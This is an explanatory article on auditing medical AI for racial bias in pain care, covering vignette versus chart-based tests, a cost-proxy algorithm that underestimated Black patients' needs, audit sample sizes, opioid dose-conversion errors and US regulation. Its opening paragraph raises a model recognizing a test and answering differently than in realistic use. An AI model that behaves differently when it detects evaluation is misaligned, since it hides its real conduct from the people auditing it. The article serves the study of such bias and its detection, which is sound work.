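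A model may recognize a test without changing its answer. To check whether recognition affects the answer, a researcher could present the same patients in an obvious test and in realistic charts, then compare the gaps in treatment. If the gap between Black and White patients were wider in the charts, vignettes would be understating the bias. The researcher would first have to rule out differences in length and wording as the cause.

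### What an audit of a working system can find

An audit of a system in use examines the patients it affected. The best-known example in medicine involves a widely used algorithm, not a chatbot. Ziad Obermeyer's research, which KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) discusses, showed that the algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. It predicted future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients' needs appeared smaller.

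A counterfactual pair would have missed this problem. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. Researchers could find the bias only by comparing patients' scores with how ill the patients were. A chatbot that reads charts could fail in the same way if staff had recorded some patients' pain less often.

Regulators have not always required an evaluation of bias. The review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues cites a survey of FDA-approved AI tools for clinical decisions in which none of the tools included one.

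An audit of pain treatment would start with a log of the model's recommendations, what the clinician then ordered and how much pain the patient had afterward. The log needs to record recommendations and orders separately so that auditors can tell whether a gap came from the model or the doctor. At an opioid rate of about 30%, the audit would need around 500 patients in each of two groups to reliably detect an eight-percentage-point gap between them, by the formula for the minimum detectable difference. Because real patients differ in more than race or sex, the audit would find gaps that deserve investigation but would not prove their cause. A vignette test of the same system could then check whether the patient's identity alone changes the advice.

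### Bias and ordinary dosing errors

A model that treats patients the same regardless of gender or race can still recommend a dangerous dose. When a doctor switches a patient from one opioid to another, the right dose depends on the relative strength of the two drugs. By common conversion tables, 1 mg of oral hydromorphone is about as strong as 5 mg of oral morphine. A patient who takes 80 mg of morphine a day would therefore need no more than 16 mg of hydromorphone, and usually less at first, because tolerance to one opioid only partly carries over to another. A model that replaced the morphine milligram for milligram would recommend 80 mg of hydromorphone, five times the equivalent dose, which could stop the patient's breathing.

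If a model made a dosing mistake equally often for Black and White patients, a counterfactual test would find no bias, even if the model made the mistake every time. A hospital should therefore check that the model's doses are correct before checking whether they are equal for both groups.

It is hard to say in general whether bias or dosing errors would do more harm. In the Mount Sinai study, Black unhoused patients received about three more opioid recommendations per 100 than unlabeled patients. A fivefold overdose in one patient out of 100 could easily do more harm. But an overdose is easier to catch, because a pharmacist or a simple computer check can compare any one prescription with a safe range. A small bias can go unnoticed because each decision looks reasonable on its own.

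Even if a model makes dose-conversion errors at the same rate for every group, those errors can harm one group more if its members need conversions more often. In the United States, most people with sickle cell disease are Black, and many of them take opioids for years. A model that converted doses badly would put these patients at particular risk even if their race had no effect on its output.

### Who has to test

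Utah's pilot agreements with Doctronic and Legion both require human review in phases to compare the AI with licensed providers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This is a sensible way to find unsafe prescription renewals, but agreement with doctors is the wrong standard for bias. If doctors under-treated a group's pain and a model copied them, the two would agree. The Doctronic pilot excludes pain medication and Legion's covers psychiatric drugs, so this is not an immediate problem, but it would become one if the state extended the same method to painkillers.

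For hospitals and clinics, the most relevant federal law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applied this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI. The rule gave providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

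As issued, the rule put these duties on the organization that uses a tool, not the company that builds the model. This has advantages, because a hospital knows its own patients and settings, and the same model can recommend different doses depending on how it is run. But few clinics have the staff to run thousands of prompts or calculate a minimum detectable difference, and the rule did not prescribe a particular test. A clinic could reasonably ask the vendor for test results, then check a smaller number of its own cases.

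The focus on inputs also suits older tools better than chatbots. A hospital can find and remove the race term in a kidney formula, but a chatbot has no such term to remove. It reads whatever the notes contain, including names, dialect and other clinicians' opinions of the patient, so a hospital would have to test its answers to find out which of these affect treatment. Section 1557 also generally applies only where care involves a provider or insurer that receives federal money. Someone at home who asks a consumer chatbot about pain would usually fall outside it, even though no clinician checks the answer.
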